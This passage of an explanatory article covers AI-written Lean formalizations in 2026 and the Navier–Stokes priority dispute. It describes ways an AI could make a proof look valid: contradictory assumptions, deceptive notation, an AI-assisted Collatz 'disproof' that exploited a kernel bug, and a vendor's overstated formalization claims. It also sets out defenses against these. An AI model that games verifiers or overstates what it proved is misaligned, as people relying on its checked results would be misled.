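| Large parts of a topology textbook, January 2026 | 130,000 | two weeks |
| Caffarelli–Kohn–Nirenberg theorem on fluid flow, autumn 2026 | 414,000 | about 48 hours |
| Fermat's Last Theorem, September 2026 | 13 million | 11 days |

The theorem on fluid flow comes from *Autoformalization is now very easy* (Armstrong, 2026). Scott Armstrong, a mathematician at the Sorbonne, formalized it with collaborators. They also took about 36 hours to formalize a 145-page research paper that Armstrong had co-written. In April, Armstrong hadn't expected to be able to do this by the end of the year.

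At the Kepler project's pace of 25,000 lines per work-year, 13 million lines would have taken people about 520 work-years. This comparison exaggerates how much faster the AI was, because AI-written proofs are often much longer than necessary. Math Inc.'s formal proof about packing balls in 24 dimensions shrank from about 500,000 lines to 200,000 after pruning. The 11 days are also elapsed time, and many copies of a model may have been working at once. Kevin Buzzard, who has £1 million over five years for a project to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem, wonders in Xena Project's *FLT* (2026) whether Anthropic spent more.

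Anthropic's proof follows a 1995 account of Andrew Wiles and Richard Taylor's argument. It works only for prime exponents of 17 or more, but an earlier formal proof covered the smaller odd primes. Buzzard was 99.9% sure the theorem was true before Anthropic started, and thinks the project adds essentially nothing new to our understanding of the mathematics. The project is evidence that AI can translate thousands of pages of difficult research into Lean, which is a different skill from discovering a proof.

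### Does the formal statement match the theorem?

In *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena Project, November 2026), Buzzard lists four questions to ask about a Lean proof, especially one written by AI. Does the formal statement match the theorem in words? Does the code compile? Does the code prove that statement? Does it exploit a bug in the kernel?

Buzzard uses Fermat's Last Theorem to illustrate how a formal statement can fail to match the intended one. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is at least 3. In Buzzard's deliberately faulty version, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3. Natural numbers in Lean include 0, so a = b = c = 0 and n = 3 give 0 + 0 = 0, which refutes the statement. Lean still accepts the definition because a false statement can be well formed. Requiring a, b and c to be positive fixes the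 error.

People notice this kind of error when they try to prove the statement and can't. An error that makes the theorem easier is more dangerous, because the proof then succeeds. For example, if the formal statement also required a and b to be equal, you would only have to show that 2aⁿ = cⁿ is impossible, which follows because the nth root of 2 is irrational. A theorem with contradictory assumptions is even easier to prove, since anything follows from a contradiction. In a discussion among Lean users, Rute (2025) gave contradictory assumptions as a simple way for an AI to make a proof look valid, but said that such tricks had been rare so far.

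Lean's conventions can also hide a mistake. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) gives an example that amounts to defining n as the smallest natural number that isn't the sum of two natural numbers. No such number exists, because every natural number is itself plus 0. But Lean's function for finding the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty. A careless translation into Lean therefore sets n to 0, and Lean accepts calculations with a number that the original text failed to define.

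Such errors spoiled a large project in 2026. Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with 45,000 verified declarations. It reported that its AI system had formalized 56% of the target statements in one of the books. Bastounis and colleagues quote Jack McCarthy, a Lean user who examined that book and concluded that the system had formalized none of them accurately. Meta had relied mostly on other AI models to check whether the translations were faithful.

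For some theorems, even an expert can't easily check the formal statement. Mathlib has over 100,000 definitions, but it lacks many that research mathematics needs, so a project may have to supply its own. Xena Project describes a proposed formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, that needs more than 10,000 lines of code on top of Mathlib.

The same difficulty arises for a theorem with a formal proof, the classification of finite simple groups. A group is a system of symmetries, and the finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups. The theorem sorts them into several infinite families and 26 exceptions, called the sporadic groups. The AI company Axiom announced a formal proof in 2026. The file with the statement imports more than 250,000 lines from Tau Ceti, an AI-generated Lean library. About 5,600 of those lines contain the definitions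 that determine what the theorem means, including those of most of the sporadic groups, which Mathlib lacks. Buzzard hadn't met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups carefully.

Buzzard thinks Axiom's proof is the strongest evidence that the statement is right. If a faulty definition left a group off the list, the claim that every finite simple group is on the list would be false, and a sound kernel would not accept any proof of it. But the proof could still succeed if a definition were too broad, because a longer list makes the claim easier to prove, so someone still needs to read the 5,600 lines.

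### Does the code compile?

When Lean compiles a project, it works through every file, expands each proof into a term and sends the term to the kernel. This is routine for a small project, but not for 13 million lines. Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its Fermat proof before the announcement. He put the code in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment, because AI-written code could in theory delete files. When he tried to compile it, he ran out of memory. Anthropic then gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. The code compiled there, but Xena Project reports that it took nearly 20 times as long as Mathlib.

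Most readers can't repeat a check of this size and have to rely on someone who has. Projects are also getting bigger. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that one theorem's Lean project already has more than 50 million lines and that Lean users are proposing libraries of over a billion. The current method of running independent checkers can't handle projects this large.

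A proof may also stop compiling when Lean is updated. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* applied Buzzard's questions to its website's own 26 Lean files and found that two no longer compiled under the latest release. A new release doesn't make a theorem false, but to check the proof, a reader needs the version of Lean it was written for.

### Does it prove that statement?

A Lean project can compile without proving its main theorem. The keyword `sorry` stands in for a missing proof, and the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* warns that the editor can mark a theorem as successful even though it depends on another theorem that contains `sorry`. A project can also declare a new axiom, which Lean accepts without proof. A command that lists the axioms behind a theorem exposes both problems. Most theorems should need only Lean's three standard axioms, which include the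 axiom of choice.

That command isn't enough if the code is deceptive. Lean files can define new notation and run programs while they compile, so a file could change what a symbol in the theorem means or add a theorem without sending it to the kernel. The manual puts AI-written proofs that nobody has reviewed in the same category as malicious ones, and recommends a program called *comparator* for high-risk cases. It works as follows:

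1. A person writes the formal statement in a separate file, the "challenge", without using the AI's code.
2. Comparator compiles the AI's project in a sandbox and exports the finished proof as data.
3. Outside the sandbox, comparator confirms that the exported theorem is the same as the one in the challenge and uses only permitted axioms.
4. It then runs the proof through Lean's kernel, an independently written checker, or both.

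The independent checker is usually nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in the programming language Rust. In Lean's example settings for comparator, nanoda is optional and the permitted axioms are the three standard ones.

Buzzard ran comparator on Anthropic's Fermat proof, and the proof passed. The statement of Fermat's Last Theorem takes one line and uses only whole numbers and powers, so a reader can check the challenge file in a minute and ignore the other 13 million lines. Comparator is less helpful for the classification of finite simple groups, because the challenge file there would need all the definitions that nobody has checked. For about 38 of the 290 papers with Lean code in OpenAI's October release, the code doesn't state the main theorem, and OpenAI never claimed it did.

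### Does it exploit a bug in the kernel?

On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. For example, 6 gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. Kumar's proof contained no `sorry`, and both Lean's kernel and a version of nanoda accepted it, but it was wrong and relied on a bug in the kernel.

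Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the code to a short proof of "False", a statement that should have no proof. Anyone with a proof of False can prove any statement. De Moura traces the bug to the way the kernel handled certain nested definitions. To process them, the kernel built a helper definition that left out some parameters the original didn't use. The kernel therefore never checked those parameters, and an invalid expression there could go unnoticed. Lean's ordinary checks would have caught the expression, but the code bypassed them by sending the definition directly to the kernel. Lean's developers had a fix ready within an hour of Gopinathan's report.

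Nanoda did check the missing parameters, but it had an unrelated bug, and the proof was built to get past both checkers. Nanoda's developers had fixed their bug a week before Gopinathan's report, so an up-to-date copy would have rejected the proof. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI had seen the nanoda bug report.

Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, wrote in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that got past a proof assistant's kernel. Two days later, de Moura provided some. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had used an AI specialized in cybersecurity to look for further mistakes in Lean's kernel, and the independent checker nanoda caught every mistake the AI found. These deliberate tests show that a second check adds protection, but not that nanoda has ever exposed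 a false theorem people believed. How much protection it adds depends on how independent the checker is. Another checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the kernel because its author had copied that part of the kernel's design.

### A checker with its own proof

Using more checkers reduces the risk of a shared bug, but a proof about the checker can rule out whole classes of bugs. Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer, began working towards such a proof with Claude on 30 July. Breitner (2026) recounts in *Riemann con leche* that the first attempt was too slow because it justified every step of each proof separately in set theory. The eventual checker, con-leche, instead has one general proof that covers everything it accepts. Claude wrote both the checker and its proof under Breitner's close supervision.

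The proof shows that any collection of definitions and theorems con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, meaning a collection of sets that satisfies them all. No model can satisfy False, so if set theory is consistent, con-leche can't accept a proof of False. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, because Gödel showed that a consistent system strong enough for arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. Con-leche can check all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds, which is fast enough for ordinary use.

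Lean's official kernel checked the proof about con-leche, so a bug in the kernel could in principle still have let a mistake through. A bug in the software that turns con-leche into a running program could also cause errors. To reduce that risk, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust and then proved that the translation, con-ron, follows the same checking method. According to de Moura, Lean now comes with con-leche, con-ron, nanoda and lean4lean, and one command checks a proof with all four. In November, Lean users used con-leche to check the Riemann proof.

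One worry behind this work was that an AI agent might look for a bug in the kernel because that was easier than finding a proof. In December 2026 Breitner called this theoretical. He said he had seen "publicity stunts" that made an agent look sneaky, but had never seen an agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone had explicitly asked it to. Breitner works on Lean's checkers and would probably hear of a clear case, but it could still have happened without his knowing.

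Mistakes in describing a theorem are probably much more common than kernel bugs. When Artificial Wasteland examined its 26 files, six kernels accepted all of them, but 13 statements on the website overstated what the files proved. This is a small sample from one site, but a better kernel would not have caught any of the 13 errors.

### The paper beside the Lean proof

AI companies often publish a Lean proof together with a paper in ordinary mathematical language. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced such a pair on 8 September. Bastounis and colleagues argue that the Lean proof doesn't show the paper's argument is correct, because the two may differ.

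In autoformalization, an AI usually drafts a Lean version of a written proof, runs Lean, and revises the draft until Lean accepts it. The final version doesn't have to follow the original. If the written proof contains a mistake, the AI has to depart from it to produce a version that Lean accepts.

Bastounis and colleagues demonstrated this with GPT-6 Astra. They gave it the true statement that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, along with a faulty proof that factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². That product is −1 at x = 0, where the original expression is 1. Astra returned a Lean proof based on the correct factorization, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted it, although the written proof was wrong.

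They then found two places where OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper differs from its Lean code. One is a lemma about solving an auxiliary equation with a given input, F. The paper's version needs bounds on m + 4 derivatives of F to control the first m derivatives of the solution. The Lean version needs m + 5, so the paper's lemma is stronger than the one Lean checked.

The difference comes from how each proof adds up waves. Both proofs split F into waves labelled by pairs of whole numbers, k. If m + 4 derivatives of F are bounded, the wave labelled k has size at most about |k|^−(m+4), where |k| is the length of the pair. Solving the equation can make a wave larger by a factor of about |k|, and taking m derivatives multiplies it by up to |k|^m. The product of these is about |k|^−3, and its sum over all pairs is finite because in two dimensions any exponent below −2 is enough. The Lean proof uses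 one more derivative and gets |k|^−4, which also works. This calculation gives no reason to doubt the paper's lemma, but Lean has checked only the weaker lemma.

The other mismatch is in a bound on the pressure, which OpenAI uses to prove that a solution is unique. The paper's bound depends on the size of the difference between two possible solutions. The Lean version also depends on how steeply that difference varies from place to place. The paper cites a published theorem about the operators that relate pressure to velocity, while the Lean proof uses only an easier case of that theorem. Bastounis and colleagues found both mismatches with Astra's help, confirmed them by hand and expect there are more.

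They accept that the Lean code shows OpenAI's theorem to be correct, and they don't claim that the written proof is wrong. *NavierStokesAndEuler*, OpenAI's description of the Lean project, says that the project formalizes the "results" in OpenAI's papers. It doesn't say that the code follows the written proofs step by step. The mismatches are consistent with that description, and they are a problem only for a reader who treats the Lean code as a substitute for refereeing the paper.

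Bastounis and colleagues also argue more generally that no program can decide, for every mathematical text, whether a faithful translation into Lean exists. Their proof uses definitions like the "smallest number" that turned out not to exist, because no program can always tell whether such a number exists. This limits a translator that must be right about every possible text, but it doesn't prevent a faithful translation of a particular paper. Buzzard's impression, for example, was that Anthropic's Fermat project faithfully followed the published argument.

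How much a reader still has to check therefore depends on what they want to use. Someone who needs only the main theorem can rely on the Lean proof after checking the formal statement, its definitions and the reports from independent checkers. Someone who wants to use the paper's lemma with m + 4 derivatives has to check the written argument or make do with the Lean version. A reader who wants to understand the proof also needs an explanation. Buzzard's Fermat project includes a guide that will let people explore the modern proof, but he doubts that Anthropic will write one.

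## The Navier–Stokes problem and the dispute over credit

A computer-checked proof shows that a theorem is true, but not where its ideas came from. That question led to a public dispute in September 2026, when OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem days after OpenAI heard rumors about two mathematicians working on related questions. The mathematicians had been using OpenAI's tools.

### What the prize problem asks

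The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a moving fluid. For a fluid of constant density, they are:

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + ν∆u + f, and ∇·u = 0

Here u is the fluid's velocity at each point, p is the pressure, ν is the viscosity (internal friction) and f is any outside force. The left side of the first equation is the acceleration of a small parcel of fluid, and the right side adds up the forces on it. The second equation means the fluid can't be compressed. Most of the difficulty comes from (u·∇)u, which contains the velocity twice, so doubling the velocity quadruples this term.

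The problem is whether a fluid's motion that starts out smooth, with no sudden jumps in the velocity or in any of its rates of change, always stays smooth, or whether the speed can grow without limit in a finite time. Mathematicians call the second possibility a *blowup* or *singularity*. Friction tends to even out differences in velocity, but nobody knew whether it always did so fast enough to prevent a blowup. Real fluids consist of molecules and can't move infinitely fast, so a blowup would mean that the equations had stopped describing the real fluid.

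In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made the Navier–Stokes problem one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. Charles Fefferman of Princeton wrote the official description, under which a proof of any one of four statements solves the problem.

| Statement | Space | Outside force | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | unlimited | none | the motion always stays smooth |
| B | a box that repeats in every direction | none | the motion always stays smooth |
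| C | unlimited | smooth force allowed | the motion can break down |
| D | a box that repeats in every direction | smooth force allowed | the motion can break down |

A blowup is easier to construct with an outside force than without one. In its paper on the result, *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes* (2026), OpenAI explains that you can put any incompressible flow into the equations and call whatever is left over the outside force, so the equations hold automatically. The hard part is finding a flow that blows up while that force stays smooth. Without an outside force, the leftover has to be zero.

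OpenAI proved C and D, which meets the official terms. But A and B remained open, because a fluid that breaks down under an external force might never break down without one.

### The strategy of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa

"Ten years ago, nobody believed there was a singularity for Navier-Stokes," Diego Córdoba of the Institute for Mathematical Sciences in Madrid says in Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. Many did expect one for the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction. In 2013 Thomas Hou and Guo Luo used computer simulations to find such a singularity, or blowup, inside a cylinder whose top and bottom halves spin in opposite directions. Most researchers then took a similar approach, simulating a likely blowup and proving that the errors in the simulation don't matter.

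Luis Martínez-Zoroa, a former doctoral student of Córdoba, developed a method that builds a flow in layers and doesn't need a computer. Tao (2026) describes how each step adds a small, rapidly varying correction to the existing flow. The slower part of the flow amplifies this correction exponentially until the correction dominates, just before the blowup time. The next, finer correction can then begin. After infinitely many layers, the flow blows up.

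Each layer also needs a small adjustment to the outside force, and these adjustments can add up to a force that isn't smooth. For example, suppose the adjustments are waves with heights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and wavelengths 1/4, 1/16, 1/64 and so on. The heights add up to 1, but the waves get steeper without limit. By 2023 Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had constructed a blowup for a version of the Euler equations, but its force was too rough for the prize rules.

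Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University found a way to keep the force smooth. They worked on this for almost a year, using Claude and OpenAI's Codex, and had their breakthrough on 15 August 2026. By 22 August they had a Lean proof of a blowup for the three-dimensional Euler equations with a smooth force. They wanted to make the argument readable before publishing it, because the AI had produced what they called "the worst writeup we had ever seen in the history of mathematics" (Tao 2026, *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium*). Tao wrote that post the night before OpenAI's announcement, and already thought it looked very feasible to extend the result to Navier–Stokes.

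### How OpenAI's agents found the proof

OpenAI had been training a new model since 28 August. On 1 September its researchers heard that someone had solved two of the Millennium problems, and they used the new model to run agents on all the open ones and a few other questions. The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. For Navier–Stokes, some groups of agents tried to prove A or B, and others C or D.

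Nearly 100 agents first solved an easier problem, taking about 50 hours to find a blowup for the Euler equations with no outside force. OpenAI's staff then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler result. On 5 September, 88 hours after the first agents started, a group of about 10,000 had a proof. GPT-6 Astra needed another 17 hours to formalize it in Lean.

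OpenAI told reporters that the solution cost "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The agents produced about 300 billion tokens across all the problems, including 130 billion on Navier–Stokes. Willison calculated that 300 billion tokens would cost $15 million at the public price for GPT-6 Astra. At that price, the Navier–Stokes work alone would cost $6.5 million, roughly 150 times the cost per solution in the FrontierMath Erdős trial.

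Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Alpöge that the model had found the proof "with very little human input". But OpenAI's staff chose which versions to try, decided to concentrate on Navier–Stokes, and encouraged groups to explore different approaches. They also used Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others. Dan Roberts, an OpenAI researcher quoted by TechSpot, compared this to a bumblebee pollinating flowers.

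OpenAI says the ideas came from the agents, and Bubeck says nobody on the team knew enough about fluid dynamics to contribute to the mathematics. The argument was therefore probably the agents' own, but people directed the search. That makes the result less clearly autonomous than the unit distance proof, which the model produced in one attempt.

### How the vortex breaks down

The proof describes a fluid that starts at rest and develops a vortex. In the vortex's core, fluid spirals towards the central axis and flows out along it, upwards and downwards. The fluid spins faster as it moves inwards, like a skater pulling in their arms. The core keeps shrinking and speeding up until the speed becomes infinite at a single point.

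The blowup requires only finite energy. Each time the time left before the blowup falls by a factor of 10,000, the core becomes about 100 times narrower and 100 times faster, and its volume falls by a factor of about a million. Kinetic energy is proportional to volume times speed squared, so the core's energy falls by a factor of about 100.

The speed has to grow slightly faster than the radius shrinks, so that rotation gradually outpaces friction. Speed multiplied by radius grows tenfold only after the remaining time has shrunk by a factor of more than 10¹⁰⁰.

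The hardest part is the ring where the core meets the calmer fluid outside. Keeping the vortex going there would take a force that becomes infinite, which the prize rules don't allow. The proof therefore adds small ripples to the ring. A very weak force starts each ripple, and differences in speed within the vortex then amplify it.

The ripples' velocities average to zero around the ring, but they still transfer momentum. Fluid moving outwards rotates slightly faster than average, and fluid moving inwards rotates slightly slower. Both movements carry rotation outwards, just as two negative numbers multiply to give a positive one. The ripples' size and direction are chosen so that this transfer replaces the infinite part of the force. Friction eventually damps each ripple, and finer ones replace it. After further corrections, the remaining force is smooth.

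The written proof is about 165 pages long. Some of its lemmas differ from the ones Lean checked, but the Lean proof establishes the main theorem. The approach is similar to the layered method, since both use a larger flow to amplify small disturbances at ever finer scales. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on recent Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) calls OpenAI's strategy "closely related" to one suggested by Córdoba, Martínez-Zoroa and Fan Zheng. One version of OpenAI's paper omits them from its history of the problem, but the society read a version that cites them, so OpenAI apparently added the references. Fefferman told Quanta Magazine that Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa were the heroes of the story.

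### What each side says happened

OpenAI contacted Alpöge and Buckmaster on 6 September, believing that they had also solved Navier–Stokes, but learned that they had solved the Euler problem with a smooth force. The two sides discussed coordinating their announcements. OpenAI suggested that Buckmaster could be lead author of a rewritten version of its Navier–Stokes proof, but he declined.

Their accounts of these conversations conflict. Buckmaster says that Bubeck twice asked for Alpöge to be removed from authorship and threatened Buckmaster's career. In TNW's *OpenAI's Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit*, Bubeck denies ever asking to remove Alpöge from Alpöge's own work. He says they were discussing who should write up OpenAI's proof, and that it seemed inappropriate for an Anthropic employee to do so. He apologized for the remark about Buckmaster's career, calling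 it an "extremely poor choice of words". TNW couldn't verify either account.

Alpöge and Buckmaster published just before midnight on 7 September, earlier than they had planned, and OpenAI followed about 12 hours later. OpenAI acknowledges that Alpöge and Buckmaster solved the forced Euler problem first, and it claims priority only for Navier–Stokes.

The more important question for judging the model is whether it had learned from their drafts. Buckmaster had put drafts into Codex throughout the project, and he asked OpenAI whether the model had access to them or had trained on them. He says OpenAI answered only the first question, replying that the model didn't look up user data.

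On 8 September OpenAI said that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the pair's work before publication. It added that "de-identified data" from the pair's use of its products was unlikely to have helped improve its models, but that it couldn't rule this out. The next day, OpenAI said in a statement to the New York Times that it was "impossible" for Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the previous two months to have influenced the system, including through training (quoted in Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize*).

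Those two months include the August breakthrough, so if the statement is accurate, it rules out the most valuable drafts. It doesn't cover the earlier part of the project, and it mentions only Buckmaster's prompts. TNW lists what could help settle the matter: which OpenAI products and plans the pair used, whether OpenAI could train on that data, and the agents' logs.

### What hints and training data change

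A solution is less impressive if the solver had help, and the amount of help depends on what the solver knew. Gowers proposed measuring a proof's difficulty by the number of hints an expert would need, which is useful here.

The rumor was that someone had solved two Millennium problems. It apparently didn't specify which ones or how, since OpenAI tried all of them. Even a rumor this vague can affect what people attempt, because a mathematician who works for years on a famous problem risks finding nothing, and news of a solution makes that risk seem much smaller. Willison compares this to computer security, where a rumor that a program has a flaw can be enough for someone to set agents searching for it. The rumor was wrong, because Alpöge and Buckmaster hadn't solved Navier–Stokes, but it still led OpenAI to spend millions of dollars.

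Knowing which method to use helps much more. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's papers were public, so the agents could have learned about the layered method from the stored internet or from training. Mathematicians routinely use published work, and doing so doesn't make the proof less new. But it means the success is better evidence that a model can complete a promising research program than that it can invent one.

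Alpöge and Buckmaster's drafts would have helped even more, because they contained a way to make the force smooth, the step missing from the published work. If the model had learned that step from the drafts, Alpöge and Buckmaster would deserve some of the credit for the Navier–Stokes proof. Buckmaster was suspicious because few other people were trying to solve the problem with a smooth force. That isn't strong evidence of a leak, since the official description includes versions C and D, which allow a smooth force, and OpenAI assigned agents to every version.

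OpenAI says that the two teams' proofs differ significantly. Its agents also found an Euler blowup without a force, which Alpöge and Buckmaster hadn't yet published or claimed. This is some evidence that the agents could work without the drafts, although a model can learn an idea and use it in a different proof. The clearest test would be to train a model without the disputed data and see whether it still finds a proof. Outsiders can't do this, or even repeat the original run, because OpenAI hasn't released the model. TNW's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* notes that checking the proof in Lean can't show where its ideas came from.

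The dispute also affects mathematicians who use these tools. Willison asks whether someone who partly solves a Millennium problem with ChatGPT could be helping a later model solve it for somebody else before they finish it themselves.

### Blowup without an outside force

On 20 November, the day Alpöge released the Riemann proof, Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a Navier–Stokes blowup without outside force. With Matei Coiculescu, they also published a proof of the unforced Euler blowup, which OpenAI's agents had found in September. Both results have Lean proofs. Tao (2026) reports in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the mathematicians relied heavily on AI for both. The results are therefore achievements of experts working with models rather than of models working autonomously.

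The Navier–Stokes proof follows the more common computer-based approach. It starts with an approximate flow that repeats the same pattern at ever smaller scales. If each repeat is half the size of the last, the equations make it move twice as fast and last a quarter as long. Infinitely many repeats then take only 1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + … = 4/3 times as long as the first, so the speed becomes infinite in a finite time.

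The next step is to prove that an exact solution exists close to the approximate one. The square root of 2 is a simple example. A computer might give 1.414, whose square is slightly less than 2, while the square of 1.415 is slightly more. An exact root must therefore lie between them, even though the computer never found it. Doing this for an entire flow is much harder, because a small error at one scale could grow at the next.

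Other researchers had been following the same approach. In September a separate group used a neural network to find a promising candidate for an unforced Euler blowup, but Tao (2026) noted that no one had yet rigorously proved its stability and that doing so might take enormous effort.

Mathematicians understand the two November proofs to different degrees. Tao describes the Euler paper as human-readable. The strategy of the Navier–Stokes proof is also broadly clear, but the paper is only "technically human-readable" and needs more work to become a properly written proof.

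### The Clay Mathematics Institute's position

The Clay Mathematics Institute hasn't awarded the prize. Its *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026), dated 11 September, said that the problem had "apparently been settled" and that the evaluation would be "deliberately unhurried". Under the rules summarized in MathWorld's *Millennium Prize Problems*, a solution must appear in a qualifying publication, wait at least two years and gain general acceptance among mathematicians, so the institute can't consider any of the 2026 results before late 2028.

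OpenAI has said it doesn't intend to claim the prize, but the money could still go to people whose ideas made the solution possible. On the social network Mastodon, theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes a rule that lets the institute recommend including other people in the award if a solution "depends crucially" on insights they had already published. The post suggests that Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa could receive the prize under this rule. As of 23 November, the institute listed the problem as "active", a label it also gave the Riemann hypothesis.

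## The hundreds of results OpenAI released from October 2026

On 6 October 2026, four weeks after announcing its model's Navier–Stokes proof, OpenAI released 722 papers by the same model. They contain 372 groups of results on open problems. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems, so it made at least some progress on roughly 9% of them. During the next two months, models from OpenAI and Anthropic settled several more famous problems.

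### One prompt and three hours

By 21 September the model had resolved more than 100 long-standing problems, according to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*. OpenAI said that almost every result in the October release came from one agent given one prompt. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) contrasts this with the 10,000 agents that worked on Navier–Stokes.

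According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took as much computing as roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, very roughly estimate this at 1 to 20 million tokens, or $100 to $1,000. Even if all 4,000 attempts had used 20 million tokens each, the total would have been 80 billion tokens, less than the 130 billion for Navier–Stokes alone.

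If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, OpenAI spent on average between about $1,100 and $10,800 for each group of results. That is well below the $44,000 or more per solution in the FrontierMath Erdős trial, although the problems were different. There were also exceptions, such as a partial result on the Riemann hypothesis, which didn't come from OpenAI's standard procedure and probably took much more computing.

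The release doesn't fit the pattern Gowers noticed in August, when most notable results were examples or counterexamples. Leech and colleagues count only 78 counterexamples among the 372 groups (21%), and most of the others prove or disprove a general statement by a general argument.

### The success rate

Several papers can belong to one group, so a success rate is better calculated by group than by paper. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI claimed a full solution for 63% of the groups and a solution to special cases for another 27%.

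| What OpenAI claimed | Groups | Share of 4,000 problems |
|---|---|---|
| Full solution | about 234 | 5.9% |
| Solution to special cases | about 100 | 2.5% |
| Other progress | about 37 | 0.9% |
| Total | 372 | 9.3% |

These rates are approximate. OpenAI rounded the number of attempts, and a group may answer more than one of the problems it posed, which would make the true rate higher. Any errors mathematicians find will lower it.

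OpenAI staff had earlier reported a success rate of 45%. Leech and colleagues point out the difference but don't explain it. The earlier rate may have been higher because the model started with a shorter, more promising list of problems. It had solved about 100 by 21 September. If its success rate up to then was 45%, it had attempted about 220, and it would then have produced about 270 more results from the remaining 3,800 problems, a rate of 7%. The staff may also have counted successes differently or allowed more attempts per problem.

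The choice of problems matters as much as the model when comparing success rates. In Google DeepMind's trial, Gemini correctly answered 13 of 700 Erdős problems (1.9%) as Erdős had meant them, but many of those problems were obscure. OpenAI's list included much better-known ones. Leech and colleagues report that the apparent proofs cover 90 (18%) of the 500 most important open problems in mathematics, as ranked by AI models. The success rate was higher if the model didn't attempt all 500.

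Other reports give slightly different totals. *OpenAI一次性公开377项AI数学成果* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report from 8 October, gives 377 results instead of 372 without explaining why. OpenAI may have added results after the release, since at least one paper in the collection is dated 7 October. The five extra results would raise the success rate only from 9.3% to 9.4%. Some reports also give 719 papers instead of the original 722 because OpenAI withdrew three.

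### How much of the release has been checked

The three withdrawn papers shared a sign error, and none had Lean code. They make up less than 1% of the papers without Lean code, but OpenAI withdrew them within two days, before mathematicians could have read more than a small part of the collection. The withdrawals are therefore weak evidence of how many errors remain. OpenAI also repaired 14 papers, and Leech and colleagues consider such repairs normal for research mathematics.

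Estimates differ on how many results have Lean code. Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026) gives OpenAI's figure of 300 formalized main results, or 42% of the 719 remaining papers. Buzzard counts 290 theorems with Lean code, but for about 38 of them, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. That leaves about 252, or 35% of the original 722 papers.

Paper 194, one of the 38, claims to prove Lech's conjecture. This conjecture in commutative algebra dates from 1960 and concerns the multiplicity, a number that measures how complicated a ring is near a point. The paper's Lean code proves only Corollary 5.4. Buzzard calls this "already an impressive achievement", but a reader who sees that the paper comes with Lean code could wrongly conclude that a computer has checked a proof of the whole conjecture.

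Some papers also depend on others in the release. One claims to settle Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions, the question of whether an algorithm can tell if any given polynomial equation has a solution in fractions. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no algorithm can do this for whole-number solutions. The usual plan for extending that result was to find a particular kind of formula that picks out the whole numbers among the fractions, but nobody could find one. The model's 62-page proof avoids this step. It relies instead on two other papers from the release, so an error in either would leave the problem open. Nobody had confirmed those two papers when Leech and colleagues wrote about them.

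On 12 November, Buzzard wrote for the Xena Project that nobody had yet systematically checked whether the Lean code compiles and proves what the papers claim, though he had no reason to expect any of it to fail. The theorems with suitable Lean proofs are therefore very likely correct, but specialists still need to check most of the other papers.

### What OpenAI disclosed

Before the release, OpenAI asked several mathematicians to form an external advisory board. They instead set up an independent body, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. AGMAI has nine unpaid members, including Gowers, Wood and the physicist Edward Witten. It can advise any AI company but has no power over their decisions.

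The group asked mathematicians how companies should release AI results and received more than 600 replies. AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), published a week before OpenAI's papers, recommends that if somebody understands a result, a mathematician should take responsibility for the paper, submit it to a journal and give talks about it. If nobody understands the result yet, the paper recommends that the company release much more information about how it got the result. The table compares the main recommendations with what OpenAI did.

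| AGMAI's recommendation | OpenAI's release |
|---|---|
| Publish the prompts for each result | Prompts for ten results |
| Summarize the model's reasoning for each result | Summaries for ten results |
| Give the time and estimated cost of each result | Estimates in hours of ChatGPT Pro, averaging about three |
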